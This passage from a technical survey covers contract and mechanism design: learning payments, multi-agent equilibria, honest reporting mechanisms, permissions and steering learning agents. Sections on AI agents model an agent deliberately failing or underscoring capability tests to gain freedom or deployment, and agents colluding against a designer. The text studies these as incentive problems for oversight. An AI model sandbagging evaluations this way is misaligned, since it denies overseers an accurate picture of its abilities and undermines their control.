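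The algorithm again rounds promises to a grid and runs in polynomial time, and its rule again matches the best fully obedient one only if the agent ignores gains of up to $\varepsilon$. Bollini and colleagues then remove this proviso by changing every contract. If $p$ is the old payment for an outcome and $r$ is the designer's reward from it, the new payment is

$$p' = (1 - \sqrt{\varepsilon})\,p + \sqrt{\varepsilon}\,r.$$

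The agent now gets a small share of the designer's reward. It may still depart from the original recommendation, but only for actions that are nearly as good for the designer. Over $H$ steps, the designer loses at most $(H+1)\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, however the agent breaks ties.

The guarantee can require a very fine grid. Suppose there are ten steps, with rewards, costs and payments between 0 and 1. To guarantee a loss of at most 0.1, the designer needs $\varepsilon$ of about 0.00008, which gives a grid of about 48 million promises for each state and step. A coarser grid might work well in practice, but the proof would not cover it.

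### Learning what to pay

The designer had to know the cost of the work and both probabilities to calculate the payment of 1 in the first example. Wu and colleagues study a designer who does not know all of this at the start and deals with a new agent in each of $T$ episodes. The table gives the growth of the designer's regret compared with using the best contracts from the start, omitting constants and logarithmic factors.

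| What the designer can pay for | Steps per episode | Agents' costs | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | One | Unknown | $T^{1/2}$ |
| Outcomes | One | Unknown | $T^{2/3}$ |
| Outcomes | One | Known | $T^{1/2}$ |
| Outcomes | Several | Known | $T^{1/2}$ |

Over a million episodes, $T^{1/2}$ is 1,000 and $T^{2/3}$ is 10,000, so if the constants are similar, the average loss per episode is about ten times as large at the $T^{2/3}$ rate.

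Unknown costs are easy to learn when the designer can pay for actions. The designer offers a price, sees whether the agent accepts, and halves the range of possible costs each time. If the designer can pay only for outcomes, the agent's choice also depends on how likely each outcome is under every action, including actions the designer does not want. The algorithm for the second row therefore uses about $T^{2/3}$ rounds to pay agents to try all the actions. If the designer knows the costs, it can adjust contracts until agents are close to switching between actions, and learn the relevant differences in probability from their choices.

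When there are several steps and the costs are unknown, the designer could treat each complete plan for the agent as a single action. This also gives regret of order $T^{2/3}$, but the number of plans grows exponentially with the number of steps, so the method is practical only for the smallest systems.

All these results assume that the agents already know their costs and the system, and respond perfectly to the current contracts. Each agent appears only once, so it has no reason to mislead the designer to get a better offer later. The designer sees the action after paying, so the results don't cover applications where the action stays hidden permanently. The results for outcome payments also require that, for every action, some set of outcomes is more likely under that action than under any other by a fixed margin. This margin is 0.8 in the first example, but it can be zero in the channel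 where the operator sees only success or failure.

Wu and colleagues offer two versions of the algorithm for problems with several steps. The faster version relies on the backward calculation, so its regret is meaningful only relative to the subgame perfect contracts. Its bound also includes a factor of $\lambda_s^{1-H}$, where $\lambda_s$ is a constant from the technical assumptions. If $\lambda_s$ is 0.5 and there are ten steps, this factor is 512. The other version avoids the factor but is not guaranteed to run quickly.

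The agent's beliefs may also be wrong. In *Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch* (2026), the designer and the agent have different models of how the system changes, and the designer must infer the agent's model to set suitable contracts. Suppose the agent in the first example believes that work leads to a good outcome 70% of the time, when the true figure is 90%. It will refuse a payment of 1, so the designer must offer 1.33. The agent then succeeds more often than it expected, and the designer keeps 0.2 instead of 0.5.

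### Several agents behind one result

When several agents contribute to one outcome, the designer cannot tell whose work produced it. Suppose two agents share a project that succeeds with probability 0.9 if both work, 0.3 if only one does, and 0.1 if neither does. Work costs each agent 0.3, and success is worth 3 to the designer.

If one agent works, the other agent's work raises the chance of success by 0.6, so a payment of 0.5 for success is enough to make working worthwhile. With this payment to each agent, both working is an equilibrium, and the designer keeps $0.9(3 - 1) = 1.8$. But if one agent does nothing, the other's work adds only 0.2, and that agent would need a payment of 1.5 to work. Both doing nothing is therefore also an equilibrium, in which the designer gets only 0.2.

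The designer can remove the bad equilibrium by promising one agent slightly more than 1.5. That agent will work whatever the other does, and the other will then work for slightly more than 0.5. This guarantees the designer just under 0.9, half of what it would get if both agents cooperated for 0.5. The designer cannot always get such a guarantee. *Combinatorial Contract Design*, a 2025 survey, describes cases in which the best contract has one equilibrium that is much better for the designer than another, and no contract can guarantee more than the worse equilibrium gives. This can happen even when each agent's work adds less to the result the more the others work.

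The order of hiring can also limit the designer. In *Online Multi-Agent Contracts* (2026), agents arrive one at a time, and the designer must make each a final offer before seeing who comes next. After all the offers have been made, the agents decide whether to work.

Thoma, Piliouras and Marris (2026), in *Deep Incentive Design with Differentiable Equilibrium Blocks*, trained a neural network to write contracts for two agents whose actions are hidden. A second network, trained beforehand, predicted which equilibrium the agents would play. They tested the contracts on random one-shot games with 2 to 16 actions per agent. When the agents played a correlated equilibrium, the contracts raised the designer's average payoff by 0.25 according to the second network, but by only 0.05 according to an exact calculation. By the exact calculation, 48% of the contracts left the designer worse off than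 offering nothing. Results were better for coarse correlated equilibrium, where the average gain was 0.20 and 25% of contracts were harmful. Thoma and colleagues suggest that the first network may have learned to exploit errors in the second network's predictions.

These games have hidden actions but no changing state. The state does change in the Coin Game, but no actions are hidden. *Fair Contracts in Principal-Agent Games with Heterogeneous Types* (2025) also has several agents in a system whose state changes, and the designer offers them all the same contract in each state. A common contract can be expensive when agents differ. Suppose two agents each do the task from the first example separately, one at a cost of 0.8 and the other at 0.4. The second would work for a payment of 0.5, but a common contract has to pay it 1 if the designer wants both to work. The designer then pays the second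 agent 0.45 more than necessary on average, even if it knows which agent is which.

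## Setting rules when agents hold private information

To avoid overpaying agents with low costs, a designer has to offer different contracts. If it cannot tell the agents apart, it has to ask them about their costs, and they may lie. In the last example, the agent that would work for 0.5 could get 1 by claiming the higher cost.

In economics, an agent's type is what it privately knows about itself, such as its costs, values or abilities. A designer could use bids, questionnaires or rounds of negotiation to learn agents' types, but cannot search through every possible mechanism.

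### Why honest reports are enough

The revelation principle lets the designer search only among direct mechanisms, which only collect reports of agents' types and recommend actions. If any mechanism has an equilibrium with a certain outcome, some direct mechanism has an equilibrium with the same outcome in which agents report their types honestly and follow the recommendations.

The proof starts with any mechanism and one of its equilibria. The equilibrium strategies specify what messages each type sends and how it acts on the replies. In the new mechanism, the designer asks each agent for its type, sends the messages that type would have sent, and recommends the action that type would have taken. If every agent is honest and obedient, the outcome is the same as before. If an agent could gain by reporting a false type and then acting however it liked, it could also have gained in the original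 mechanism by sending the false type's messages and taking the same actions. The original strategies would then not have been an equilibrium.

For example, when two bidders have values drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the higher bidder wins and pays its own bid, each bids half its value in equilibrium. The designer can instead ask the bidders for their values and use half of each value as the bid.

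The proof assumes nothing about payoffs, so it applies with or without money. It guarantees that honesty and obedience form an equilibrium, but not that it is the only one. In games with several stages, whether the result holds depends on the equilibrium concept, as Sugaya and Wolitzky's counterexample showed.

### Lying and disobeying at once

In an auction, the designer allocates the object itself, so it only has to deter agents from lying about their private information. A designer who cannot control agents' actions must also deter them from disobeying its recommendations after they report. Checking for lies and disobedience separately is not enough, because an agent may benefit from lying and then disobeying even if it would not benefit from doing either alone.

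Suppose some agents can take action A or action B, and others can take only B. Agents that can do both value A at 3 and B at 0. For agents that can only do B, taking it costs 1, so the designer pays 1 to anyone who reports "b", meaning "I can only do B", and recommends B to them. The designer recommends A to everyone else. An agent that can do both has four options, because it can make either report and then take either action.

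| | Follows the recommendation | Takes the other action |
|---|---|---|
| Reports honestly | 3 | 0 |
| Reports "b" | 1 | 4 |

Lying alone lowers the agent's payoff from 3 to 1, and disobeying alone lowers it to 0. But an agent that does both collects the payment and then takes action A anyway, for a total payoff of 4. The designer therefore has to compare the payoff from being honest and obedient with the payoff from every combination of a false report and a later action.

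If the designer can see the action, it can pay the 1 only to agents that take B. Falsely reporting "b" and then taking A is then worth 3, no more than honesty. The designer could also forbid A to anyone who reports "b". This does not harm agents that can only do B, and it reduces the value of lying to 1.

### Charging for the delay an agent causes

When the designer wants to maximise the agents' total value, a payment rule can make honesty optimal for them even if their information changes over time. *The Dynamic Pivot Mechanism* (Bergemann and Välimäki, 2010) charges each agent for the loss its presence causes the others. The result requires quasilinear payoffs, meaning each agent's payoff is the value it receives minus the money it pays. Each agent's information must also concern only its own values and be independent of what the others know.

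Suppose two users each need one slot at a facility that can serve one user a day. Value received tomorrow counts 0.8 times as much as value received today. User A values a slot at 10 on either day, and user B values one at 7 today and 4 tomorrow. If A goes first, the total is $10 + 0.8 \times 4 = 13.2$. If B goes first, the total is $7 + 0.8 \times 10 = 15$. B should therefore go first, even though A values today's slot more.

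Without B, A would go today and receive 10. Because of B, A waits and receives the equivalent of 8, so B pays 2. Without A, B would still go today, so A pays nothing. After payments, B is left with 5 and A with 8.

Neither user can gain by misreporting. If B pretended to be in no hurry, it would go tomorrow for free and receive 3.2 instead of 5. If A claimed that tomorrow's slot was worthless to it, it would go today but pay the 3.8 that B loses by waiting, leaving A with 6.2 instead of 8. B also cannot lower its price by changing its report, because the price depends only on A's report.

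In general, let $W$ be the highest total value available and $W^{-i}$ the highest total for the others if agent $i$ were absent. Agent $i$'s payments are set so that it ends up with $W - W^{-i}$, its contribution to the total. It cannot affect $W^{-i}$, so it does best when the designer maximises the true total, and the designer can do that only if the agent is honest. The payment at each step is

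$$p^i_t = \sum_{j \ne i}\left[v^j(a^{-i}_t) - v^j(a_t)\right] + \delta\left[W^{-i}_{t+1}(a^{-i}_t) - W^{-i}_{t+1}(a_t)\right],$$

where $a_t$ is the chosen allocation, $a^{-i}_t$ is the best allocation without agent $i$, $v^j$ is agent $j$'s value, and $\delta$ is the discount factor. For B, this gives $(10 - 0) + 0.8(0 - 10) = 2$.

Agents report again at every step, so the rule still works if their values change at random. Honesty is optimal for an agent even if it knows the others' current reports, although the agent may later learn something that makes it regret the allocation.

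A simple daily auction would also have worked here. A would bid up to 2 to go today rather than tomorrow, B would bid up to 3.8, and B would win at a price of 2. But Bergemann and Välimäki show that auctions can fail when one user has many tasks. Suppose user 1 has a new task worth 10 every day, and user 2 has a single task worth 4. User 1 should go every day, for a total of 50. In an auction, user 2 would bid up to 4 every day, so user 1 would earn $6/0.2 = 30$ by always winning. User 1 would earn 40 by letting user 2 go first and then using the facility for free, but this would lower the total value to 44. The pivot mechanism charges user 1 only 0.8 a day, the value user 2 loses by waiting one more day, so user 1 has no reason to let user 2 go first.

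A designer with a known stake in the allocation can add that stake to the total value, as if the designer were another user. If the operator in the two-user example gains 3 when A goes first, the total value of that order is 16.2, which is higher than that of the other order. A then goes first and pays 0.8, and both users still do best by reporting honestly.

### Who keeps the money

In the two-user example, the designer collects 2. It might want to give the money to A, who has to wait, but A would then have a reason to exaggerate its loss. For instance, A could claim that tomorrow's slot was worth only 8, which would raise B's payment to 3.6 without changing the order. If A's values were public, B could safely pay A directly.

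Susan Athey and Ilya Segal solved this problem in a 2013 paper. Their balanced team mechanism keeps all the money among the agents at every step and also allows for hidden actions. It builds on an older idea for one-shot problems, in which each agent receives the average benefit its report brings the others, calculated over everything the others might report. The others fund this payment, but they can't change it by distorting their reports because the average doesn't depend on what they actually report.

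Balancing the budget weakens the other guarantees. Honest reporting maximizes an agent's expected payoff given what it expects of the others, but the agent might do better by lying if it knew their reports. Agents may also want to leave once they learn more. Bergemann and Välimäki note that Athey and Segal's mechanism can keep them in if they are patient and the effect of their starting types fades over time. The pivot mechanism keeps agents in without either condition.

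### The price of private information

A designer that wants to maximize its own payoff, rather than the total payoff, has to decide how much to leave the agents. An agent's information rent is what it earns because the designer doesn't know its type.

Suppose a designer can serve a user on two days at no cost and wants to maximise undiscounted revenue. The user values today's service at either 10 or 6, with equal probability, and only the user knows which. The designer sells both days together before the user learns tomorrow's value. To keep the low-value user, the designer can charge no more than that user expects the two days to be worth.

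| Chance that tomorrow's value equals today's | Price for both days | Rent of a user with value 10 today |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 12 | 8 |
| 75% | 13 | 6 |
| 50% | 14 | 4 |

The high-value user always keeps a rent of 4 for today. The rent for tomorrow depends on how much today's value reveals about tomorrow's value. If tomorrow's value is a fresh draw, the user knows no more about it than the designer does when they sign the contract, so the user earns no rent for it.

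Alessandro Pavan, Ilya Segal and Juuso Toikka gave a general treatment of private information that changes over time in 2014. They measure persistence by the impulse response, which is the change in a later type that results from a small change in the current one. To find an agent's rent, they add up the effects of its initial information on all later steps, weighting each by its impulse response. This requires quasilinear payoffs, because they infer the payments from the agent's total payoff.

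The designer can reduce rents by giving less to agents that report low values. If three quarters of users had a permanent value of 10, the designer would earn more by charging 20 for both days, which would bring in an average of 15 per user instead of 12. The remaining quarter would not be served, even though serving them costs nothing.

This plan is also hard for the designer to stick to. Tomorrow, the designer will want to offer the service for 6 to the users it turned away. A high-value user that expects this will wait and keep 4, instead of paying 20 today and keeping nothing. A designer using the pivot mechanism isn't tempted to change its plan, because the plan with the highest total today is still the best plan tomorrow. It only has to commit to the current day's payments.

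### Permissions

A designer can sometimes forbid the alternatives to an action instead of paying for it. This works if the designer can enforce the ban, for example by controlling access to equipment, accounts or software. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) studies permissions for AI agents whose aims and abilities the designer does not know. It treats a prohibition as an infinitely large fine.

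One example needs no money. An agent learns a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and then chooses an action. The designer wants the action to equal the number, and its loss is the square of the difference. The agent prefers to overshoot by a fixed amount $b$, called its bias. With no limit on its action, an agent with a bias of 0.25 causes the designer a loss of $0.25^2 = 0.0625$.

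A cap of 0.75 reduces the average loss to 0.042. It binds only when the number is above 0.5, and in those cases the designer's preferred choice averages 0.75. For biases up to one half, the best cap is $1 - b$, so agents with a larger bias should have less freedom.

Suppose the designer doesn't know the agent's ability, and the agent's bias depends on that ability. A weak agent can take actions up to 0.8 and has a bias of 0.1. A strong agent can take actions up to 1 and has a bias of 0.4. If the designer knew the agent's ability, it would set no cap for a weak agent and a cap of 0.6 for a strong one. But a strong agent can pretend to be weak by failing a test on purpose, and then take actions up to 0.8. The designer therefore has to set the same cap for both. If the two types are equally likely, the best cap is about 0.71.

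If the weak agent has the larger bias, the conflict disappears. The designer caps the weak agent at 0.6 and the strong one at 0.9. A strong agent would only lose freedom by deliberately failing the test, and a weak one cannot pass it. Bergemann and colleagues prove a general result for caps: a designer with test results can do as well as one that knows each agent's ability, provided the best cap never falls as ability rises. When bias always increases with ability, testing does not help the designer.

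Their version of the revelation principle covers agents that can hide an ability but not fake one. It requires that if one type can pass for a second, and the second for a third, the first can also pass for the third. Otherwise, the step in the proof where one type copies another's messages might fail.

Bergemann and colleagues also identify which behaviour a designer can support with rewards and prohibitions, if rewards add to the agent's payoff and do not depend on the state. In the simplest case, the designer wants each type to take a single action, and any type can claim to be any other. With two types, the designer can succeed exactly when swapping their actions would not raise their combined payoff. Suppose A is worth 3 to type 1 and 1 to type 2, and B is worth nothing to either. The designer can get type 1 to take A and type 2 to take B by paying between 1 and 3 for B. It cannot get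 the reverse, because any payment large enough to attract type 1 to B also attracts type 2. With more types, the designer has to check that the combined payoff would not rise in any cycle where each type takes the next one's action. If agents also learn something after reporting, a similar test applies to their actions after each report. Checking a given plan takes polynomial time, but finding the best plan can be much harder.

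Permissions can also restrict how often an agent acts or what it knows. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2026) considers an AI that decides whom to treat and may or may not share the designer's aims. The designer limits the share of people the AI can treat and how informative its inputs are. When the designer does delegate, the best input restrictions are lopsided and may, for instance, let the AI learn who would benefit from treatment but not who would be harmed.

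### Earning permission

A designer can reward an agent's earlier conduct with a permission the agent wants. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (Tian, 2026) gives an example with two agents competing for one future assignment. Each agent chooses a performance level $a$ between 0 and 1, which reduces its payoff by $a^2/2$. The designer gives agent 1 the assignment with probability $\tfrac12 + \mu(a_1 - a_2)$, and otherwise gives it to agent 2. If the assignment is worth $V$ and the discount factor is $\delta$, each agent performs at $\delta V \mu$. With $V = 1$, $\delta = 0.8$ and $\mu = 0.5$, each performs at 0.4 without any payment from the designer.

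However, the reward is limited because probabilities must lie between 0 and 1. Here, $\mu$ cannot exceed 0.5, and the designer cannot get more than 0.4 without finding an assignment that the agents value more.

The same instrument backfires if good performance leads to tighter restrictions. In another of Tian's examples, an agent takes a test before the designer decides whether to deploy it. The agent can score anything up to its true ability, and falling short by $s$ reduces its payoff by $s^2/2$. The designer considers ability dangerous, so each extra point on the test lowers the probability of deployment by 0.5. If deployment gives the agent a payoff of 1 and the discount factor is 0.8, an agent with ability 0.9 scores only 0.5.

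If the designer commits to ignoring the score half the time, the agent scores 0.7, and if the designer always ignores the score, the agent scores 0.9. Using the test more therefore lowers the scores. A designer that knew exactly how much the agent valued deployment could add back the missing 0.4 to find its true ability. But if agents value deployment differently, the same score can come from an able agent hiding a lot or a less able one hiding little.

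### Reports, hidden actions and permissions together

Tian combines these instruments in one model, which is motivated by AI agents but not specific to them. At each step, the agent learns its current type and reports it. The designer then sets permissions and recommends an action for each thing the agent might learn next. The agent learns more private information and chooses among the actions it is both able and allowed to take. The designer may see only the result, or evidence from monitoring, and decides how much of that evidence to use when it later deals with the agent.

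The general part of the paper does not require quasilinear payoffs. Its revelation principle covers a single agent and extends to several. A design is incentive compatible if it meets three conditions at every step. First, an agent that reports honestly must want to follow its recommendation. Second, an agent must not gain by reporting falsely, even if it then takes whatever action suits it best. Third, the continuation values used in these comparisons must be the ones the design delivers. These conditions extend the earlier method of promised values to agents that report private information.

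Tian then assumes quasilinear payoffs to calculate the best design. The designer can lose in three ways. It leaves the agent an information rent, it may have to leave a further rent because the agent can understate its type but not overstate it, and it can't use some designs because the agent's actions are hidden. Hidden actions don't add a rent to this calculation.

In one example, the designer grants an agent an amount $q$ of some resource, such as computing time, and the agent privately chooses its intensity of use, $a$. The agent gains $\eta q$, where $\eta$ is its private type, and loses $(a - 0.1)^2$. The designer gains $qa - q^2/2$. The initial type is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and each later type is half the previous one plus a random change. The designer's rewards can change by at most 0.4 per unit of intensity.

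Because of information rents, the designer treats the agent as if its type were

$$\eta_t - (1 - \eta_1)\,0.5^{\,t-1}.$$

For an agent whose type starts at 0.6 and happens to stay there, Tian's formulas give the following amounts.

| Step | Known type, chosen intensity | Private type, chosen intensity | Private type, hidden intensity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
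| 3 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 0.8 |

In the first two columns, the designer sets the intensity itself. The agent receives more of the resource over time because its initial advantage in information fades. The designer therefore has a reason to expand permissions gradually even without learning anything about the agent's trustworthiness. The reduction caused by hidden intensity rises from 0.1 to 0.4 as the grant grows, because a larger grant calls for stronger incentives than the rewards can provide. If rewards could respond without the assumed limit, hidden intensity would not make the designer worse off in this example.

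### Collusion, deficits and agents that walk away

Each agent in these designs compares honesty only with deviations it can make alone, but agents that coordinate can do better. In the two-user example, A could agree to say that waiting costs it nothing. B would still go first but pay nothing, and the two could share the 2 that B would otherwise have paid the designer.

Collusion can also change the outcome. Suppose three users vote on when to close a facility for repairs. Closing on Monday is worth 1 to each of the first two, and Tuesday is worth 5 to the third, so the pivot mechanism should pick Tuesday. If the first two each claim that Monday is worth 6, the mechanism picks Monday. Neither pays anything, because Monday would still win 6 to 5 if only one of them voted. Competition for permissions has the same weakness. The two agents that each performed at 0.4 would both be better off if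 they agreed to do nothing and left the assignment to chance. Bergemann and colleagues leave designs that would deter collusion to future work.

If agents know something about each other, the designer can reward reports that predict what the others say. Tian finds that large enough rewards of this kind can eliminate lies when there are finitely many types and different types expect sufficiently different reports from the other agents. With a continuous range of types, agents may still gain from small lies. For example, if understating a value by $x$ gains an agent $0.1x$ but reduces its rewards by $10x^2$, any understatement smaller than 0.01 still benefits the agent. Agents that agree on their reports in advance can also defeat this check.

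The designer's budget also depends on what agents can do if they refuse to take part. In the pivot mechanism, an agent that leaves gets no slot, so both users gain by staying. Suppose instead that A already owns today's slot. A can use it and earn 10, so it will not wait for 8 without compensation. To make honesty optimal for both under the same principle, the designer must pay A the 3.8 that B gains by going first, while B pays only the 2 that A loses. The designer must cover the difference of 1.8, which equals the total value added by the better order.

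Tian requires only that an agent be willing to join at the start, after it has learned its initial type. That suits a designer that can hold agents to a long contract. If agents can leave later, as they can in the pivot mechanism, a designer that charges them up front for expected future benefits cannot count on them to stay when those benefits fail to arrive.

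## Steering agents who are still learning

Most of the designs so far assume that agents work out their best response before they act. Many agents instead learn by trial and error, and while learning they may turn down an offer that would benefit them. A designer can still plan for such agents if, in the long run, each does about as well as it would have by sticking to one good strategy.

### What a learning agent guarantees

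Suppose the agents play the same game for $T$ rounds. Each round is a complete play of the game, so ten steps of the shared channel would make one round, after which the buffers start afresh. Let $v^t_i(a, x^t_{-i})$ be what agent $i$ would earn in round $t$ from strategy $a$, payments included, given what the others do in that round. The agent's regret is

$$R_i(T) = \max_a \sum_{t=1}^{T} v^t_i(a, x^t_{-i}) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} v^t_i(x^t_i, x^t_{-i}).$$

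A no-regret learner is an agent whose average regret, $R_i(T)/T$, is at most zero in the limit, whatever the others do. Simple rules achieve this. Under multiplicative weights, for example, the agent plays each action with a probability that grows exponentially with what the action would have earned so far. The agent's regret is of order $\sqrt{T}$, so after a million rounds its average regret is roughly a thousandth of the largest reward. The agent doesn't need to know the game or what the others want.

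Agents with no regret can still be stuck in a bad equilibrium. In the stag hunt, a hunter earns 3 for hunting hare, and 4 for hunting stag if the other hunter does too. Two hunters who always choose hare have no regret, because either would have earned nothing by hunting stag alone. Stag is the better choice only if the other hunter chooses it more than three quarters of the time, so two learners who begin by choosing it half the time will usually drift towards hare. The no-regret guarantee also applies only to averages. *A Controllability Perspective on Steering Follow-the-Regularized-Leader Learners in Games* (2026) points out that average play can settle while the agents' strategies keep changing.

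Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2024) ask in *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* whether a designer can cheaply move such agents to an equilibrium of its choice. The designer knows the game and a bound $R(T)$ on each agent's regret over $T$ rounds, but not how the agents learn. It succeeds if the average payment per round and the distance from the target both fall to zero as $T$ grows. The distance is the sum, over all outcomes, of the absolute difference between how often each outcome occurs and how often it should. If the target is a single outcome and the agents miss it in 5% of rounds, the distance is 0.1.

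### A small bonus and a guarantee

Suppose the target is a Nash equilibrium of a one-shot game in which rewards lie between 0 and 1, and no agent randomises at the equilibrium. The designer offers each agent the following payments.

| | All the others follow the target | Somebody else departs |
|---|---|---|
| Agent follows the target | $\alpha$ | $1 + \alpha$ |
| Agent departs | 0 | 0 |

The payment of 1 is the kind of promise Monderer and Tennenholtz used. It makes following the target at least as good as any alternative, whatever the other agents do. Adding the bonus $\alpha$ makes it better than any alternative by at least $\alpha$.

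An agent that departs from the target in a share $\delta_i$ of the rounds therefore has an average regret of at least $\alpha\delta_i$. With payments, it can earn up to 3 in a round instead of 1, so Zhang, Farina and colleagues scale up the regret bound, using a factor of 4 to be safe. This gives

$$\delta_i \le \frac{4R(T)}{\alpha T}.$$

Let $\varepsilon = 4nR(T)/T$, where $n$ is the number of agents. At least one agent departs from the target in at most a fraction $\varepsilon/\alpha$ of the rounds, and the distance from the target is at most $2\varepsilon/\alpha$. Each agent's average payment is at most $\alpha + \varepsilon/\alpha$, because the designer pays the extra 1 only when somebody departs. A larger bonus $\alpha$ brings the agents to the target sooner but costs more. Setting $\alpha = \sqrt{\varepsilon}$ keeps both the distance and the average payment to at most $2\sqrt{\varepsilon}$.

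With two agents and $R(T) = \sqrt{T}$, this bound is about 0.18 after a million rounds, so the agents miss the target in at most 9% of them. After a hundred million rounds it is about 0.06. The bound shrinks as $T^{-1/4}$, so halving it takes 16 times as many rounds. The total payment keeps growing even though the average falls, and could reach about 180,000 per agent after a million rounds and 5.7 million after a hundred million.

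These figures allow for a target that agents could leave without loss if there were no bonus. Steering is much easier in the stag hunt. With its rewards divided by 4, hunting stag together is worth 1 and hunting hare is worth 0.75. If the designer guarantees 1 to a hunter left alone with the stag, a hunter who switches to hare loses 0.25 even without a bonus. By the same argument, each hunter abandons the stag in at most 0.8% of the first million rounds and receives an average of at most 0.008 per round from the designer. If several equilibria would suit the designer, it should steer towards one that agents would clearly lose by leaving.

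### Budgets that are too small

Suppose the designer in this stag hunt can spend at most 100 in total, however long the agents play. While both hunt hare, it can tempt one to switch only by offering more than 0.75 for hunting stag alone. The hunters could take the money whenever such an offer appears and hunt hare in all other rounds. The designer would run out of money after at most 133 offers, and the hunters would then hunt hare forever. Their average regret would still approach zero, because only a limited number of rounds could have gone badly for them. Zhang, Farina and colleagues use a similar argument to prove that no fixed total budget is enough to steer every group of no-regret learners.

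A cap on the payment in each round does not prevent steering in one-shot games, where the designer never has to pay an agent more than 2 per round. But it can prevent steering in games with several stages if the designer sees only the path of play, and not what agents would have done at points the game never reached.

A stag hunt with three hunters shows the difficulty. Chance picks one of four situations with equal probability. In each of the first three, a different hunter acts alone and earns 0.5 for choosing hare or nothing for choosing stag. In the fourth, the hunters choose in turn, starting with one picked at random. If anyone chooses hare, the game ends and all three get nothing. If all choose stag, each gets 1. Hunters do not know which situation they are in when they choose. In one equilibrium everybody chooses stag and earns 0.25 on average, and in another everybody chooses hare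 and earns 0.125.

In the bad equilibrium, a hunter who switched to stag would give up 0.125 on average. The designer could pay it for choosing stag when it acts alone, but that situation is just as common after everybody has switched, so the payments would never end. The designer could instead pay a hunter who chooses stag just before another chooses hare, which never happens in the good equilibrium. While the others are still choosing hare, this requires the fourth situation with the hunter who switched going first. If another hunter goes first, the game ends before the designer can see what this one would have done. The hunter would therefore be paid in only one round in twelve, so the payment would have to be at least $0.125 \times 12 = 1.5$.

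With $n$ hunters the necessary payment is $n/2$, so any fixed cap is too low for a large enough group. Zhang, Farina and colleagues show that steering works again if the cap can rise over time. Their designer pays everyone a small bonus if nobody has visibly departed from the target, and otherwise makes a large payment to each agent that has not departed. The average payment falls as $T^{-1/8}$ and the cap rises as $T^{1/8}$. This guarantee is weak. For the three hunters, with regret of $\sqrt{T}$, it begins to apply only after about seven billion rounds, when the large payment is 144. Halving the bound on the average payment then takes 256 times as many rounds.

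### Targets that involve randomisation

Payments alone may not bring agents to an equilibrium in which they randomise. Suppose two agents each gain 1 when their actions match and lose 1 when they don't, and matches harm somebody else. The designer would like them to randomise evenly, since that is the equilibrium with the fewest matches. But agents that match every time have no regret, and the designer has to pay each of them at least 2 to make a mismatch stable. Zhang, Farina and colleagues prove that the designer has to keep spending money for as long as payments stop the agents from matching.

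The designer can avoid this by doing the randomising itself and telling each agent what to do. Obeying is then a single strategy, so the designer can steer agents towards it as it would towards any equilibrium without randomisation. In the game of chicken, the designer would keep the recommendations and promises described earlier and add a small bonus for obeying, which breaks the tie for an agent told to yield. In the limit, the agents reach the full total of 10.5 and the bonus costs nothing on average.

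The same method works for correlated equilibria and, more generally, for any Bayes correlated equilibrium, including in games with several stages. A designer that sees the agents' full strategies can also compute the best target while steering, but the bound then shrinks only as $T^{-1/6}$.

Zhang, Farina and colleagues tested the version that sees only the path of play on four small games:

- Kuhn poker, a simplified form of poker, with three players
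- Battleship on two-by-two grids, with two shots each
- a game in which a smuggler, who earns 5 for getting an illegal item through, offers a sheriff bribes of up to 2
- a game in which two drivers compete for passengers and get nothing if they arrive at the same time

The designer paid nothing for the first ten rounds. It then steered the agents towards the equilibrium with the highest total payoff. In poker, where the total is always zero, it chose the equilibrium that was best for player 1. The agents reached the best value in every game and for every type of equilibrium tested. The experiments used four payment levels, each double the one before, and higher payments worked faster but cost more. In most cases a cap of 8 or less brought the agents exactly to the target, so the theorem is far too pessimistic for these games. However, all the agents used the same learning rule, a version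 of counterfactual regret minimisation popular in computer poker, so the results are weaker evidence about agents that learn in other ways.

### When the designer knows roughly how agents learn

The hunters for whom the fixed budget failed were unusually stubborn. Under many ordinary learning rules, two hunters who both choose stag often enough will keep choosing it without payment. A designer that knows something about the agents' learning rule can therefore eventually stop paying them.

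Huang, Thoma and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Steer Markovian Agents under Model Uncertainty*, study agents with short memories. An agent's policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The agents' next policies depend only on their current policies and rewards:

$$\pi_{t+1} \sim f(\cdot \mid \pi_t, r + u_t),$$

where $r$ stands for the agents' own rewards and $u_t$ for the designer's payments. Huang and colleagues argue that this suits people, who tend to give too much weight to recent experience. The designer does not know the rule $f$, but it has a finite list $\mathcal{F}$ of candidates and can simulate each of them. It gets only one run with the real agents. Before that run, it chooses a steering strategy $\psi$ to maximise

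$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{F}|}\sum_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \mathbb{E}_{\psi, f}\left[\beta\, G(\pi_{T+1}) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} C(\pi_t, u_t)\right],$$

where $G$ measures how good the final policy is for the designer, $C$ is the expected payment, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the goal relative to the cost. The strategy can use the whole history, because the agents' past reactions are evidence of which rule they follow. Only the final policy counts towards the goal, so the target need not be an equilibrium. If it isn't, the agents may drift away once the payments stop.

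Huang and colleagues prove that the designer has a suitable strategy for steering agents that follow natural policy gradient. This learning rule multiplies the odds of an action by an exponential function of its advantage over the alternatives. The result holds if the agents start with some chance of taking every action and the designer has enough time and can make high enough payments. The designer chooses payments that make each action's advantage proportional to the logarithm of the ratio of its target probability to its current probability.

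Suppose an agent has no preference between two actions, chooses the first with probability 1/3, and has a learning rate of 0.01. The designer wants to raise that probability to 99%. At each step, it offers a payment for the first action equal to the remaining gap in log odds, which is 5.3 at the start. The gap shrinks by 1% per step, and after 500 steps the probability is 98.97%. If the designer doesn't know the agent's learning rule, it can use the early steps to identify it, as long as some payment makes the candidate rules respond differently enough to tell them apart and enough time remains afterwards to steer the agent.

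In one experiment, two agents played a stag hunt for 500 steps. Their learning rate varied randomly around either 0.7 or 1.0, and the designer did not know which. The table gives the total payments and the share of runs that ended within 0.01 of the best total.

| Designer's strategy | Slow learners (0.7) | Fast learners (1.0) |
|---|---|---|
| Designed for slow learners | 99%, cost 10.6 | 100%, cost 8.2 |
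| Designed for fast learners | 13%, cost 7.6 | 100%, cost 5.6 |
| Adapts to what it observes | 87%, cost 10.5 | 99%, cost 6.1 |

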